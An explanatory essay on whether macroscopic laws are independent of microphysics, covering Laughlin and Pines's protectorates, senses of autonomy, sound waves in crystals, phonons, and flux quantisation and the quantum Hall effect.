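# Higher-level organising principles and protectorates: are macroscopic laws independent of microphysics?

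## What it means for a law to be independent of microphysics

In physics, a higher-level organising principle is a general feature of a large collection of particles that determines how the collection behaves as a whole, whatever the particles are. One example is the regular spacing of the atoms in a crystal. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether such principles are more than consequences of the laws for the particles. This is part of an older disagreement about reductionism, the view that the behaviour of large things follows from the laws of their smallest parts.

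In January 2000 the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines argued in *The Theory of Everything* that some states of matter, which they called protectorates, obey organising principles that nobody will ever deduce from the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei, because no deductive link exists. *Microphysics* means the laws and states of the smallest parts that a given case involves, usually electrons and nuclei. A *macro-level law* is a regularity among variables of the whole system, such as pressure, the speed of sound or electrical resistance. The question is in what sense, if any, a macro-level law can be independent of microphysics.

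### The equation and the protectorates

"Theory of everything" usually stands for a final theory of all particles and forces, which physicists do not have. Laughlin and Pines gave the name to something they have had since the 1920s, the Schrödinger equation for a collection of electrons and nuclei:

iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

The wavefunction Ψ assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the particles, and the equation fixes how those numbers change with time. ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. H, the Hamiltonian, is the sum of the energies from five sources: the motion of the electrons, the motion of the nuclei, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, the repulsion among the electrons and the repulsion among the nuclei. The only inputs are Planck's constant and the charges and masses of the electron and the nuclei. The equation leaves out nuclear reactions, gravity and light, but Laughlin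 and Pines hold that only the omission of light, and possibly of gravity, matters at the scale of people.

They accept the equation. Researchers have solved it accurately for isolated atoms and small molecules, and the solutions match experiment in minute detail. The disagreement is about what else follows from it.

Laughlin and Pines define a protectorate as a stable state of matter whose generic low-energy properties depend on "a higher organizing principle and nothing else". Low-energy properties are responses to gentle disturbance, such as slow vibrations and weak currents, and the name suggests that the principle shields them from microscopic detail. The simplest example is an ordinary insulating crystal, which carries sound waves when gently disturbed, whichever atoms it contains. Other examples are the Landau Fermi liquid (the state of the electrons in ordinary metals, and of liquid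 helium-3 before it turns superfluid), superfluids such as helium-4 and cold atomic condensates, superconductors, band insulators, ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and the quantum Hall states. Some protectorates do not need quantum mechanics. Ball bearings in a shallow bowl, for example, settle into a crystal pattern by themselves. Laughlin and Pines suggest that similar principles might be at work in biology, and a companion paper, *The Middle Way*, considers undiscovered principles at scales between the molecule and bulk matter.

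Protection limits what experiments can show about microphysics. If the sound in a crystal hardly depends on the atoms, measuring that sound is a poor way to learn about them. Laughlin and Pines conclude more generally that the underlying theory is unknowable until experiments reach energies high enough to escape protection.

### Reducing and reconstructing

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists now completely knew the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. He said the only difficulty was that these laws lead to equations too complicated to solve, and he called for better approximate methods.

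In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepted reductionism, the view that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws. But he rejected a "constructionist" corollary, that someone who has those laws can use them to reconstruct the universe. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy in which the elementary entities of chemistry obey the laws of many-body physics, those of cell biology obey the laws of molecular biology, and so on up to the social sciences. He argued that no science in this hierarchy is just the applied version of the one below.

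Anderson's main reason is broken symmetry. The laws for electrons and nuclei favour no direction in space, so a molecule in an unchanging state cannot have a positive end and a negative end. Yet chemists draw ammonia as a pyramid with a negative nitrogen atom at the top and three positive hydrogen atoms at the base. Both are right because the nitrogen slips back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens some 30 billion times a second, and the unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Anderson knew of no measurable inversion for phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. In some crystals the charges line up in one direction and would not switch to the opposite direction within the age of the universe.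 The symmetric laws still hold in these cases, but the object no longer shows their symmetry. This change becomes mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, which is one reason why a computer working upwards from a few particles would have trouble finding it.

History also supports Anderson's claim that explaining each higher level from the laws below it takes new ideas. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did. But they did eventually explain it, and Anderson thought that the role of broken symmetry in inert matter was by then understood, at least in principle. His claim is much weaker than the claim that higher-level behaviour can't be derived from microphysics at all.

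### Four arguments for the missing link

Laughlin and Pines run their reasons together in a few paragraphs. They come apart into four arguments, which need different premises.

The simplest argument concerns computer memory. If the wavefunction of one particle takes N numbers to store, the wavefunction of k particles takes N^k. Suppose a coarse description of one particle uses 1,000 numbers, one for each cell of a grid ten cells wide, deep and high. Two particles need a million, because each position of one can be paired with each position of the other, and ten particles need 10^30. Laughlin and Pines put the limit of accurate solution at about ten particles and say that no computer will ever exceed it. In *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019), the physicist Barbara Drossel makes the same point with 1,000 particles, whose evolving quantum state would take more information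 to describe than the universe contains. Approximate methods can handle larger systems, and they have explained the size of atoms, the strength of chemical bonds and the elasticity of solids. But Laughlin and Pines regard these methods as "art keyed to experiment", least reliable where experiments are scarce, and so refuse to count them as deductions. They cite failures with the phase diagram of liquid helium-3 and with high-temperature superconductors. The argument assumes that there is no way to avoid storing the whole wavefunction, and calculations on real materials and proteins test that assumption.

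A separate argument is based on precision. Physicists measure some constants of microphysics with large, untidy pieces of matter. A superconducting ring gives the quantum of magnetic flux, hc/2e, and a semiconductor in the quantum Hall state gives e²/h, where e is the electron's charge, h Planck's constant and c the speed of light. Laughlin and Pines argue that these relations are exact, that the equation allows only approximate calculation for so many particles, and that "exact results cannot be predicted by approximate calculations". They conclude that nobody can have deduced the relations from the equation. They attribute the exactness instead to the breaking of a continuous symmetry in the superconductor, and to localisation, the trapping of electrons by disorder, in the Hall sample. In his June 2000 lecture *Mesoscopic Protection*, Laughlin called it simply incorrect to infer from the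 precision of such effects that they follow deductively from microphysics. The argument is weakest in assuming that a deduction must be a calculation. A general theorem about the equation is not an approximation, and it might give an exact value without anybody solving for the wavefunction. The superconducting ring and the Hall sample are the cases in which to check whether one does.

Laughlin and Pines also write that if the microphysics were different, both effects "would continue to be true and to lead to exact results". They reason that the organising principle is enough to produce the effect and does not depend on the particular content of the equation, and they conclude that the Theory of Everything is irrelevant to these effects. They set no limit on how different the microphysics could be, but there must be one. The philosopher Katie Robertson points out in *Autonomy generalised;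 or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (2021) that atoms would not be stable if matter were classical instead of quantum, and there would then be no bulk matter to have laws. Drossel notes that by Laughlin and Pines's standard the Schrödinger equation is itself a protectorate, valid at low energies and independent of the theories beneath it.

The last argument is about how people find rules. Laughlin and Pines say that somebody "locked in a room with the system Hamiltonian" could not work out the rules of a protectorate without experiments. Laughlin's later essay *Reinventing Physics* went further and called the important laws "without exception, serendipitous discoveries rather than deductions". The historical record mostly supports this premise, but the order in which people found things does not settle whether a derivation exists. Drossel quotes a version from the physicist Anthony Leggett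 that is harder to dismiss. Leggett knew of no derivation of Ohm's law, the proportionality of current and voltage, that did not need many auxiliary assumptions, and he doubted that anyone would have thought to make them without already knowing the answer. He adds that one "proves" Ohm's law quite generally and then discovers that superconductors violate it.

Laughlin and Pines make both the bold claim that there is no link to microphysics and the weaker claim that we can no longer see the link. They allow that some protectorates have prototypes for which one can at least discern a logical path to microphysics, but say that this path has vanished for superfluid helium-3, heavy-fermion metals (in which electrons behave as if they were enormously heavy) and the cuprates, the copper-oxide superconductors.

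### Four senses of independence

Memory, precision and the history of discovery are relevant to whether anyone can deduce a law, while the thought experiment about a changed equation concerns whether the law would survive the change. Philosophers call both kinds of independence *autonomy*, a word with at least two other senses. Robertson's kettle example, in which water boils at 100 °C under normal conditions, is enough to distinguish the four senses.

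A law has *deductive* autonomy if it cannot be derived logically or mathematically from the micro laws and conditions, even by a derivation too hard for anyone to carry out. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of such derivations, which Palacios sets out in *Intertheory Relations in Physics*. It requires the lower-level laws, some auxiliary assumptions, and bridge laws that connect a word like "temperature" with words about molecules. Even the textbook cases are inexact. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration varies with the distance from the centre of the earth, so only a close approximation to Galileo's law can be derived from Newton's theory. If derivations had to be exact, nearly every law would be autonomous, and if they could use any assumption at all, almost none would be. It is more useful to ask which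 assumptions went into a derivation and whether microphysics supplied them. The kettle example does fairly well by that test, and Robertson treats the connection between temperature, boiling and molecular motion as at least a plausible case of reduction.

A law that people can derive may still have *explanatory* autonomy. The state of the kettle supervenes on its molecules: there is no difference in the kettle without some difference among them. In that sense the molecules matter completely. But once one knows that the water is at 100 °C, it makes no difference which molecule is doing what. Robertson puts this in terms of probabilities. Let A be the boiling, B the temperature, and b the exact state of the molecules. Then

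P(A | b) > P(A), but P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

Taken alone, the molecular state raises the probability of boiling, but it makes no further difference once the temperature is given. This is conditional irrelevance, an idea that Robertson develops from the work of the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward (2023), in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, stresses that it comes in degrees, is relative to what one wants to explain, and is compatible with reduction. The probabilities with and without the molecular state are often only approximately equal, because a few very unusual microscopic states may be exceptions. The equality also assumes fixed background conditions, such as air pressure, since a kettle on Everest boils below 100 °C.

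Where detail is conditionally irrelevant, people can build an *effective theory*, which is reliable within a stated range of scales and uses only the variables of that range. Thermodynamics is the standard example. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives a measure of where it applies: for N particles, temperature is sharp to about one part in √N. The imprecision is ten per cent for a hundred particles, but less than one part in a trillion for a litre of water, which has some 3 × 10^25 molecules. An effective theory need not be deductively autonomous, since physicists can sometimes derive one from a more microscopic description, as McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence*.

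A law has *counterfactual* autonomy if it would still hold were the microphysics different. Whether it would hold depends on what is changed. Rearranging the molecules at the same temperature leaves the law of the kettle untouched. Replacing their hydrogen nuclei with heavier ones gives heavy water, which still has a sharp boiling point, but at about 101.4 °C. Without quantum mechanics, there would be no water. This law therefore has nearly full explanatory autonomy but only partial counterfactual autonomy. Laughlin and Pines claim more for the quantum Hall effect, where the exactness is supposed to survive as well.

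Woodward shows that *multiple realisation*, the fact that many different microscopic arrangements can realise one higher-level state or law, does not establish this kind of autonomy. Suppose everyday psychology, in which beliefs and desires lead to actions, is true of humans and also of Martians with silicon brains, but in each species the slightest change to the wiring would make it fail. The psychology has two very different realisations, yet nobody could rely on it without knowing both human and Martian neurobiology. Physicists use *universality* to describe physically different systems that share the same large-scale behaviour, down to the same numbers, and this requires much more stability than the psychology has.

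*Causal* autonomy has a mild and a strong form. In the mild form, changing a higher-level state has an effect that rearranging the parts within that state does not. In a kettle, for example, raising the temperature makes the water boil, but rearranging the molecules at a fixed temperature does not. In the strong form, which nothing about the kettle requires, the whole has effects that the parts and their laws do not account for. This conflicts with *causal closure*, the thesis that every physical event has its complete cause, or its complete probabilities, in earlier physical events.

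The same line divides two kinds of emergence. For McKenzie, an emergent property is one that the individual parts lack. Emergence is *weak* if the micro laws and conditions nevertheless fix the new behaviour, and *strong* if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes strong emergence by its conflict with causal closure at the most fundamental physical level. Drossel instead counts a reduction as incomplete, and the emergence as strong, whenever physicists bring in assumptions or approximations that are not part of the microscopic theory. Leggett's remarks about Ohm's law are therefore evidence of strong emergence on her definition, but not on the encyclopedia's, because electrons could obey the Schrödinger equation exactly even if physicists needed approximations to describe them.

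In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad described emergent properties that have deductive autonomy but hardly any counterfactual autonomy. He held that the characteristic properties of some wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. He added, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that only a whole composed in just that way has those properties, so a change of ingredients destroys them. A protectorate is almost the opposite case, since few people dispute that it is insensitive to its ingredients, but its deductive autonomy needs proof. The philosopher James Ladyman similarly separates five theses that go under the name of the autonomy of biology. He accepts that biology has its own methods and does not reduce to physics, but rejects the further thesis that physical laws are irrelevant to it.

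### Determined by a law, and indifferent to it

Drossel thinks the most interesting question Laughlin and Pines raise, but never address, is whether it is consistent to say that a microscopic law determines a system and also that the law is irrelevant because higher principles govern it. Laughlin plainly wants to say both. He calls himself a reductionist at heart, and writes that simple organised phenomena are demonstrably "ruled by microscopic laws" yet insensitive to the details of those laws. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, a commentary on Anderson's ladder, suggests that although chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, those laws may not determine everything that happens in it.

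Conditional irrelevance resolves the apparent contradiction more simply. The molecules determine the temperature, and given the temperature they no longer matter to the boiling. Drossel instead argues that exact, comprehensive microscopic laws could not coexist with complete insensitivity to them. She infers that the microscopic laws have limited validity and concludes that wholes act causally on their parts. But her argument requires complete insensitivity, and boiling in the kettle is not completely insensitive to microphysics, because the molecular state fixes the temperature and the microphysics of water fixes the boiling point of 100 °C.

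Conditional irrelevance does not, however, support the claim that no deductive link exists. If the Schrödinger equation fixes what a crystal or a superconductor does, one would expect the macro-level law to follow from it, even if the derivation is long and nobody needs it. To keep both determination and deductive autonomy, Laughlin and Pines would need a system whose behaviour is fixed by the equation but cannot be derived from it, even in principle.

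## Sound in crystals

According to Laughlin and Pines, nobody needs to prove that a crystal, their simplest protectorate, carries sound, because sound follows from elasticity, which follows from the crystal's broken symmetry. Physicists can also derive sound from the atoms, and the derivation is short enough that we can see which microscopic details matter.

### A chain of masses and springs

Take a long row of identical atoms of mass m, resting a distance a apart, with a spring of stiffness K between each atom and the next. Let uₙ be the displacement of atom n along the row. Each spring pulls in proportion to its stretch, so Newton's second law gives

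m × (acceleration of atom n) = K(uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ − 2uₙ)

Now try a wave, uₙ = A cos(kna − ωt). Here k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and the frequency ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. The acceleration of such a wave is −ω²uₙ, and uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ equals 2uₙ cos(ka). The wave therefore satisfies the equation for every atom at once if mω² = 2K(1 − cos ka), which is the same as

ω = 2√(K/m) |sin(ka/2)|

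If the wavelength is much longer than the spacing, ka is small. The sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle, so

ω = ck, with c = a√(K/m)

The law of sound is that all long waves travel at the same speed c. With a = 0.3 nanometres, K = 30 newtons per metre and m = 5 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, c is about 7,300 metres per second, between the speeds of compression waves in aluminium and silicon.

The law ω = ck is a very good approximation for long waves. The actual frequency is lower by a fraction of about (ka)²/24. This is under two parts in a million at a wavelength of 1,000 spacings, and about three parts in 10²¹ for an audible note of 1,000 vibrations per second. The shortfall grows to 1.6 per cent at ten spacings and 36 per cent at two spacings, the shortest possible wavelength.

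Real atoms also push and pull on atoms further away. Add a spring of stiffness K₂ between each atom and the next but one, and the same steps give

mω² = 4K sin²(ka/2) + 4K₂ sin²(ka)

At long wavelengths this is again ω = ck, but now c = a√((K + 4K₂)/m). If K₂ is 3 newtons per metre, a tenth of K, the speed rises to about 8,700 metres per second. Springs to more distant neighbours also change the speed but not the form of the law. A spring that reaches p atoms along adds p² times its stiffness to the sum under the root.

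The law fails if a much weaker spring also ties each atom to a fixed rail. Suppose each of these springs has stiffness K₀ = 0.3 newtons per metre, a hundredth of K. Then mω² = K₀ + 4K sin²(ka/2), and even the longest waves vibrate some 390 billion times a second, so the chain no longer carries anything like ordinary sound.

### Why broken symmetry gives sound

Moving the whole free chain by the same amount stretches no spring and so takes no energy, but the same movement does take energy when the rail is present. In the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei, the energies depend only on the particles' motion and the distances between them. Moving all the particles by the same amount in the same direction therefore makes no difference, as with the free chain. Physicists call this property translation symmetry.

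A crystal does not share this symmetry. Its atoms sit in particular places, and shifting them all by half a spacing produces a different arrangement with the same energy. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, and it also occurs in Anderson's molecules. It is spontaneous because nothing outside the crystal determines where the atoms sit.

Shifting a whole crystal uniformly doesn't change its energy, so the energy of a distorted crystal can depend only on how the displacement varies from place to place. In a long wave, neighbouring atoms move almost together, so each spring between them stretches only slightly, by an amount proportional to the wavenumber k. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its stretch, so the wave's energy and restoring force are both proportional to k². By Newton's second law, the square of the frequency ω is the restoring force per unit of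 displacement divided by the mass. Therefore ω² is proportional to k², and ω is proportional to k, as it is for sound.

The general result is Goldstone's theorem. If a state breaks a continuous symmetry, then, under fairly mild conditions, it has waves whose frequency falls to zero as their wavelength increases. *Phonons as Goldstone bosons* explains that sufficiently long sound waves in a solid therefore carry arbitrarily little energy. A crystal breaks translation symmetry in three directions, and *Higgs and Goldstone modes in crystalline solids* (2019) counts three kinds of wave, one for each direction. Typically, one is a compression wave and the other two shake the atoms sideways. The crystal also breaks rotation symmetry, but this adds no more waves, because a small local rotation is itself a pattern of local shifts.

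Sound requires slightly more than a broken symmetry. Ferromagnets also break a continuous symmetry, but the frequency of their long magnetic waves is proportional to k² instead of k. A chain can behave the same way if K₂ is exactly −K/4, because the speed c is then zero. The forces must also weaken quickly enough with distance. In a crystal of electrons on a uniform background of positive charge they do not, and compression waves keep a high frequency however long they are. Laughlin and Pines therefore overstate the case slightly when they write that a protectorate depends on an organising principle "and nothing else". Sound also needs short-range forces, a positive stiffness and ordinary inertia. These are conditions on the microphysics, though very many materials meet them.

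The principle also accounts for only some of a crystal's vibrations. If the repeating unit contains more than one atom, the atoms within it can vibrate against each other. The frequency of these *optical* vibrations does not fall to zero at long wavelengths, and no broken symmetry guarantees them. A derivation from the atoms gives both the optical vibrations and the sound waves.

### From electrons to a speed

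The symmetry argument does not determine the speed of sound. For example, a diamond made of carbon-13 instead of carbon-12 has almost equally stiff bonds but heavier atoms, so sound should travel through it about 4 per cent more slowly. Predicting the speed requires knowing the stiffness of the bonds, which depends on the electrons.

In *Emergence without limits*, the philosophers Franklin and Knox (2018) set out the approximations that lead from a real crystal to something like the chain. Electrons are much lighter and faster than nuclei, so physicists first calculate the energy of the electrons for each fixed arrangement of the nuclei. They then treat that energy as the energy that governs how the nuclei move. In a stable crystal, the nuclei sit at an energy minimum. Near almost any smooth minimum, the energy curve is close to a parabola, like that of a spring, and its curvature gives the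 stiffness. This *harmonic approximation* fails near the melting point and for solid hydrogen and helium, whose light atoms stray too far from their resting places. In other cases, physicists can improve the result by restoring the terms they dropped. Some critics object that such derivations rely on unacknowledged classical assumptions, an objection that also arises for fluids.

Physicists usually compute the landscape with density functional theory. The theory works with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates, so it avoids storing the whole wavefunction. But it has to use an approximate formula for part of the electrons' energy. For simple crystals, it generally predicts vibration frequencies to within a few per cent.

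Researchers now also train machine-learning models on such calculations to get the forces much faster. Anam, Aghoghovbia and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Assessment and Benchmark Study of Large Atomistic Foundation Models*, tested several of them. They displaced atoms in simulated crystals, computed the resulting forces and extracted the force constants, the counterparts of K and K₂. From these they predicted vibrations and heat conduction, which they compared with density functional theory and with experiment. A fine-tuned version of the model EquiformerV2 did best on the vibrations. But a model can do fairly well on vibrations without getting the forces right. Another model, MatterSim, was less accurate on the forces but still gave middling force constants, apparently because some of its errors cancelled.

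Elastic constants, which measure a crystal's stiffness under different kinds of strain, give the speed of sound directly. *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports errors of 5 and 10 per cent against experiment for two of them, using a force formula found by a machine-learning search. Speed is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a 5 per cent error in stiffness means an error of about 2.5 per cent in speed. The methods are still developing, and *Linear response for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) presents a way to compute vibrations of any wavelength from a crystal's smallest repeating unit.

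Laughlin and Pines do not count approximate calculations as deductions. This objection has some force against a predicted speed of sound, but much less against the form of the law, because ω = ck holds at long wavelengths for every stable set of short-range springs. A small error in the spring constant K causes a small error in c, but ω remains proportional to k.

### What stops mattering

An engineer can calculate the speed of sound in the chain without knowing anything about atoms. Two numbers are enough: the mass per unit length, ρ = m/a, and the elastic stiffness, E = (K + 4K₂)a, which is the force needed per unit of fractional stretch. Then

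c = √(E/ρ)

The original chain has K = 30 newtons per metre and no second-neighbour springs. In a second chain, with K = 18 and K₂ = 3 newtons per metre, K + 4K₂ is also 30, so both chains carry long waves at about 7,300 metres per second. Their frequencies differ by about two parts in a million at a wavelength of 1,000 spacings, but at a wavelength of two spacings the second chain vibrates 23 per cent more slowly.

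This is conditional irrelevance, as with the molecules in the kettle. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) defines it by the effects of intervening on a system. Changing K alone changes the speed of sound, and so does changing E, so both are relevant. But if one changes K and adjusts K₂ to keep E the same, the speed of long waves also stays the same. The springs are therefore irrelevant to that speed, conditional on E and ρ.

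Woodward requires that, at least in the ideal case, no microscopic change compatible with the fixed values makes a difference, which is a stronger demand than multiple realisation. Whether the microscopic details matter also depends on the effect being explained. Given E and ρ, the springs are irrelevant to audible sound but not to the shortest waves. Woodward claims only that the explanation in terms of E and ρ is no worse than one in terms of atoms, even for somebody who can give both, as anybody can for the chain.

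*Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* says that a higher-level theory may need the lower level to supply the values of some parameters, but not the form of its equations. Sound fits this description well, because the atoms determine the elastic modulus E and the density ρ, while the wave equation has the same form from one crystal to the next.

Robertson extends Woodward's account from causes to laws and to change over time, and distinguishes several kinds of detail that can be irrelevant. In *microstate autonomy*, the exact state of the parts does not matter. In *microlaw autonomy*, a term she takes from Franklin, the exact forces do not matter either, as with the two sets of springs. In *microtheory autonomy*, even the kind of theory does not matter. Sound in the chain also has microtheory autonomy, because the relation between ω and k is the same in quantum mechanics as in Newtonian mechanics.

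The heat capacity of a crystal, unlike the law of sound, depends on whether its atoms obey classical or quantum mechanics. In classical physics, every vibration has the same average energy at a given temperature, so the heat capacity would not depend on temperature. In quantum mechanics, a vibration can take up energy only in steps of ħω, and at low temperatures only long, low-frequency waves have steps small enough. The number of such waves grows as the cube of the temperature, and so does the heat capacity, as experiments on cold insulating crystals show. This agrees with Robertson's view that individual facts, rather than whole theories, are autonomous. Like the law of sound, the cube law has the same form across insulating crystals, but its coefficient depends on the speed of sound in each.

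### Phonons: new, though derived

A single step of energy ħω in a vibration is a *phonon*. Phonons behave in many ways like particles. They carry energy and can scatter off one another, merge and split. Physicists measure them by firing X-rays at a crystal and working out ω and k from the changes in the X-rays' energy and direction, as Dashwood (2026) describes in *The Structure of Phonons*. He also cites a survey in which physicists strongly agreed that phonons exist, while philosophers were much less sure.

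Franklin and Knox argue that phonons are emergent, meaning robust and novel, even though one can derive them by hand. Phonons are robust because they survive knocks and changes of temperature. They are novel because of the explanations they make possible, which Franklin and Knox illustrate with a simpler system. Two equal masses sit in a row between two walls, with a spring at each end and one in the middle. Suppose the middle spring glows whenever it is compressed. Explaining the flashes in terms of the masses' positions requires both positions and two linked equations. But the sum and the difference of the two displacements each obey a separate equation, and the flashes depend only on the difference, so changing to these variables lets one explain the flashes without the sum.

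A crystal works in the same way, except that each phonon variable combines the displacements of a vast number of atoms. A few of these variables may be enough to explain how the crystal conducts heat. One could translate that explanation back into atomic displacements without loss, but it would then involve so many atoms that nobody could see what had been left out or why it worked.

Knox had earlier linked novelty to a loss of information, as when temperature replaces the motions of molecules. The translation into phonon variables is exact and loses no information, because there are as many of them as there are displacements and each set determines the other. This makes it unclear why phonons should emerge from atoms and not atoms from phonons. Fortin and Pasqualini (2024), in *Emergence-Free Duality*, treat the two as dual models of the same crystal, without emergence. Franklin and Knox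 maintain that the explanations are still new, and suggest adding the requirement that emergence runs from the more fundamental to the less fundamental. They leave open what makes one description more fundamental, so their case for new explanations is stronger than their case for calling the phonons emergent.

The translation is exact only if one keeps the atoms. Dashwood derives phonons differently, by letting the number of atoms go to infinity and the spacing to zero while the length stays fixed. The chain becomes a continuous field with infinitely many variables, and ω = ck then holds at every wavelength. In a real crystal this relation fails at wavelengths near the atomic spacing, so one has to discard the field's shortest waves to match the field to the atoms. The simple law is exact here only in an idealised limit, and the microscopic theory shows how far a real crystal departs from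 it.

Emergence in Franklin and Knox's sense is not quite enough for a protectorate. They say that phonons would count as emergent even if they occurred only in aluminium, but a protectorate must persist when salt or diamond replaces the aluminium. New explanations do not guarantee this, but the symmetry argument does if the forces meet its conditions.

One might still object that deriving sound separately for each crystal would make their common behaviour look like a coincidence. In *A Middle Way*, a review of a book by the philosopher Robert Batterman, Franklin and Robertson (2022) agree that this common behaviour needs its own explanation. But they argue that microphysics can provide that explanation, and that a higher-level explanation can be better even where a derivation exists. Sound supports them, because the formula for the chain covers all sets of short-range springs at once and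 shows why the differences between them affect only the speed.

The derivation starts from atoms already in a lattice, and Laughlin and Pines could argue that the missing link is here. Strictly, a symmetry breaks only in an infinite system. The lowest quantum state of a finite, isolated crystal is a blend of all its possible positions, as ammonia's is a blend of its two forms. Franklin and Knox answer that the infinite limit is used to construct the lattice and is not needed to derive phonons from it. The distances between atoms are also just as regular in the blend, and sound depends only on those distances. Predicting which lattice a given set of atoms will form is harder. Physicists usually compare the calculated energies of candidate structures and may overlook the right one. This leaves a gap in many practical derivations, but it is not evidence that a derivation is impossible in principle.

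The crystal supports the claim that macroscopic behaviour can be insensitive to microphysics, but it counts against inferring from this insensitivity that there is no deductive link between the two. Laughlin and Pines could treat the crystal as one of their prototypes with a discernible path to the microphysics. Sound also cannot settle their argument from precision, because its speed differs from crystal to crystal, whereas the critical exponents of some phase transitions have the same values in very different materials.

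## The quantum Hall effect and magnetic flux in superconductors

The speed of sound differs between crystals, but two electrical effects each give the same number in every material that shows them, even in samples full of impurities. Both numbers depend only on Planck's constant h and the electron's charge e. These effects are the strongest evidence for Laughlin and Pines's argument from precision, that nobody can deduce exact numbers from approximate solutions.

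### Two exact numbers

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. If a hollow metal cylinder stands in a magnetic field parallel to its axis, the flux through the hole is the field strength times the hole's area. In an ordinary metal this flux rises smoothly with the field, but in a superconductor, as McKenzie describes, the flux can only be a whole multiple of h/2e, about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ weber. (Laughlin and Pines write hc/2e because they use different units.) A ring a hundredth of a millimetre across holds one quantum of flux in a field of about 26 microtesla, roughly half the earth's.

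The same quantum can be measured more precisely in a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. Under microwaves of frequency f, the voltage across the junction forms steps at whole multiples of (h/2e)f. At 70 billion cycles per second, the steps are about 145 microvolts apart.

The Hall effect is the voltage that appears across the width of a flat conductor when a current flows along it and a magnetic field points straight through it. This voltage divided by the current is the Hall resistance, which in classical physics rises in proportion to the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing studied the thin layer of electrons in a silicon transistor, at about 1.5 degrees above absolute zero and in a field of about 18 tesla. Mikhailov (2024) recounts in *Toward a New Theory of the Fractional Quantum Hall Effect* that von Klitzing varied the number of electrons and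 found plateaus on which the Hall resistance stayed at h/(ie²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and i is a whole number. On these plateaus, the resistance along the current almost vanished. The unit h/e² is 25,812.807459 ohms.

Physicists have tested whether the material affects the plateaus by comparing them directly. According to *Quantum resistance metrology using graphene* (2013), earlier comparisons of silicon with the semiconductor gallium arsenide had found agreement to 2 or 3 parts in 10¹⁰. Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, is a harder test than a second semiconductor because its electrons behave as if they had no mass, as *Graphene, universality of the quantum Hall effect* (2011) points out. Janssen, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Precision comparison of the quantum Hall effect in graphene and gallium arsenide*, found no difference between the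 two materials within 8.7 parts in 10¹¹. Ribeiro-Palau, Lafont and colleagues (2015), in *Graphene surpasses GaAs/AlGaAs for the application of the quantum Hall effect*, repeated the comparison with graphene grown by another method. Combining both results, they put the difference at −2.7 parts in 10¹¹, with an uncertainty of 6.0 parts in 10¹¹. Their graphene contained small patches of double layer, which did not visibly disturb the result.

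Measurement laboratories rely on both effects. According to BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, they adopted agreed values for the two constants in 1990. The International System of Units has fixed h and e by definition since May 2019. Laboratories now realise the volt with Josephson junctions and the ohm with Hall samples, and *A unified quantum electrical platform for synchronous metrological realization* (2026) reports uncertainties as low as the 10⁻¹¹ level for the gallium arsenide standards. The definition fixes the value of h/e² in ohms but does not guarantee that any sample has that resistance, so comparisons between materials are still real tests.

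### Why a ring holds whole quanta of flux

The electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and a single wave function ψ = |ψ|e^{iθ} describes all the pairs together. The current at each point is proportional to

ħ∇θ − qA

where q is the charge of a pair, ∇θ is the rate at which the phase θ changes from place to place, and A is the vector potential, a quantity whose sum around any loop equals the magnetic flux through the loop. Current flows only near the surface of a superconductor. On a loop deep inside the metal the current is zero, so ħ∇θ = qA. Adding this up all the way round the ring gives

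ħ × (total change in θ) = q × (flux)

The wave function must return to the same value after one trip around the loop, so its phase θ can change only by 2πn, where n is an integer. The flux through the loop is therefore nh/q. Electron pairs have a charge q of magnitude 2e, so the flux quantum is h/2e.

The result is exact because n is a whole number of turns. Bending the ring or adding impurities changes θ from place to place, but small changes cannot add a fraction of a turn. The only approximation is that no current flows in the interior. A little does, but it typically decays exponentially over about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, so in a thick ring the error is far too small to measure.

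In 1986 the physicist Steven Weinberg derived the characteristic properties of superconductors without the wave function of the pairs. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (Crowther 2014) sets out his steps. He starts from gauge symmetry: the laws of electromagnetism and quantum mechanics stay the same if one multiplies the field of every particle of charge q by exp(iΛq/ħ), for any number Λ. All charges are whole multiples of e, so Λ and Λ + 2πħ/e produce the same change. Weinberg assumes that a superconductor breaks this symmetry and keeps only the changes with Λ = 0 and Λ = πħ/e. As with sound, breaking the symmetry produces a new field, φ, which shifts by Λ when the symmetry acts. Values of φ that differ by πħ/e describe the same state, so φ can change only by a multiple of πħ/e around a ring. In the undisturbed interior, ∇φ equals the vector potential A, so this change equals the magnetic flux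 through the ring. The flux is therefore a whole multiple of πħ/e, which equals h/2e.

The other properties follow just as quickly. φ changes with time at a rate equal to minus the voltage. If the two ends of a wire had different voltages, the difference in φ between them would keep growing and the current could not be steady. A steady current therefore flows with no voltage difference between the ends, which is what zero resistance means. When there is a constant voltage V across a junction, the junction returns to the same state each time the difference in φ grows by h/2e, so the current oscillates 2eV/h times a second.

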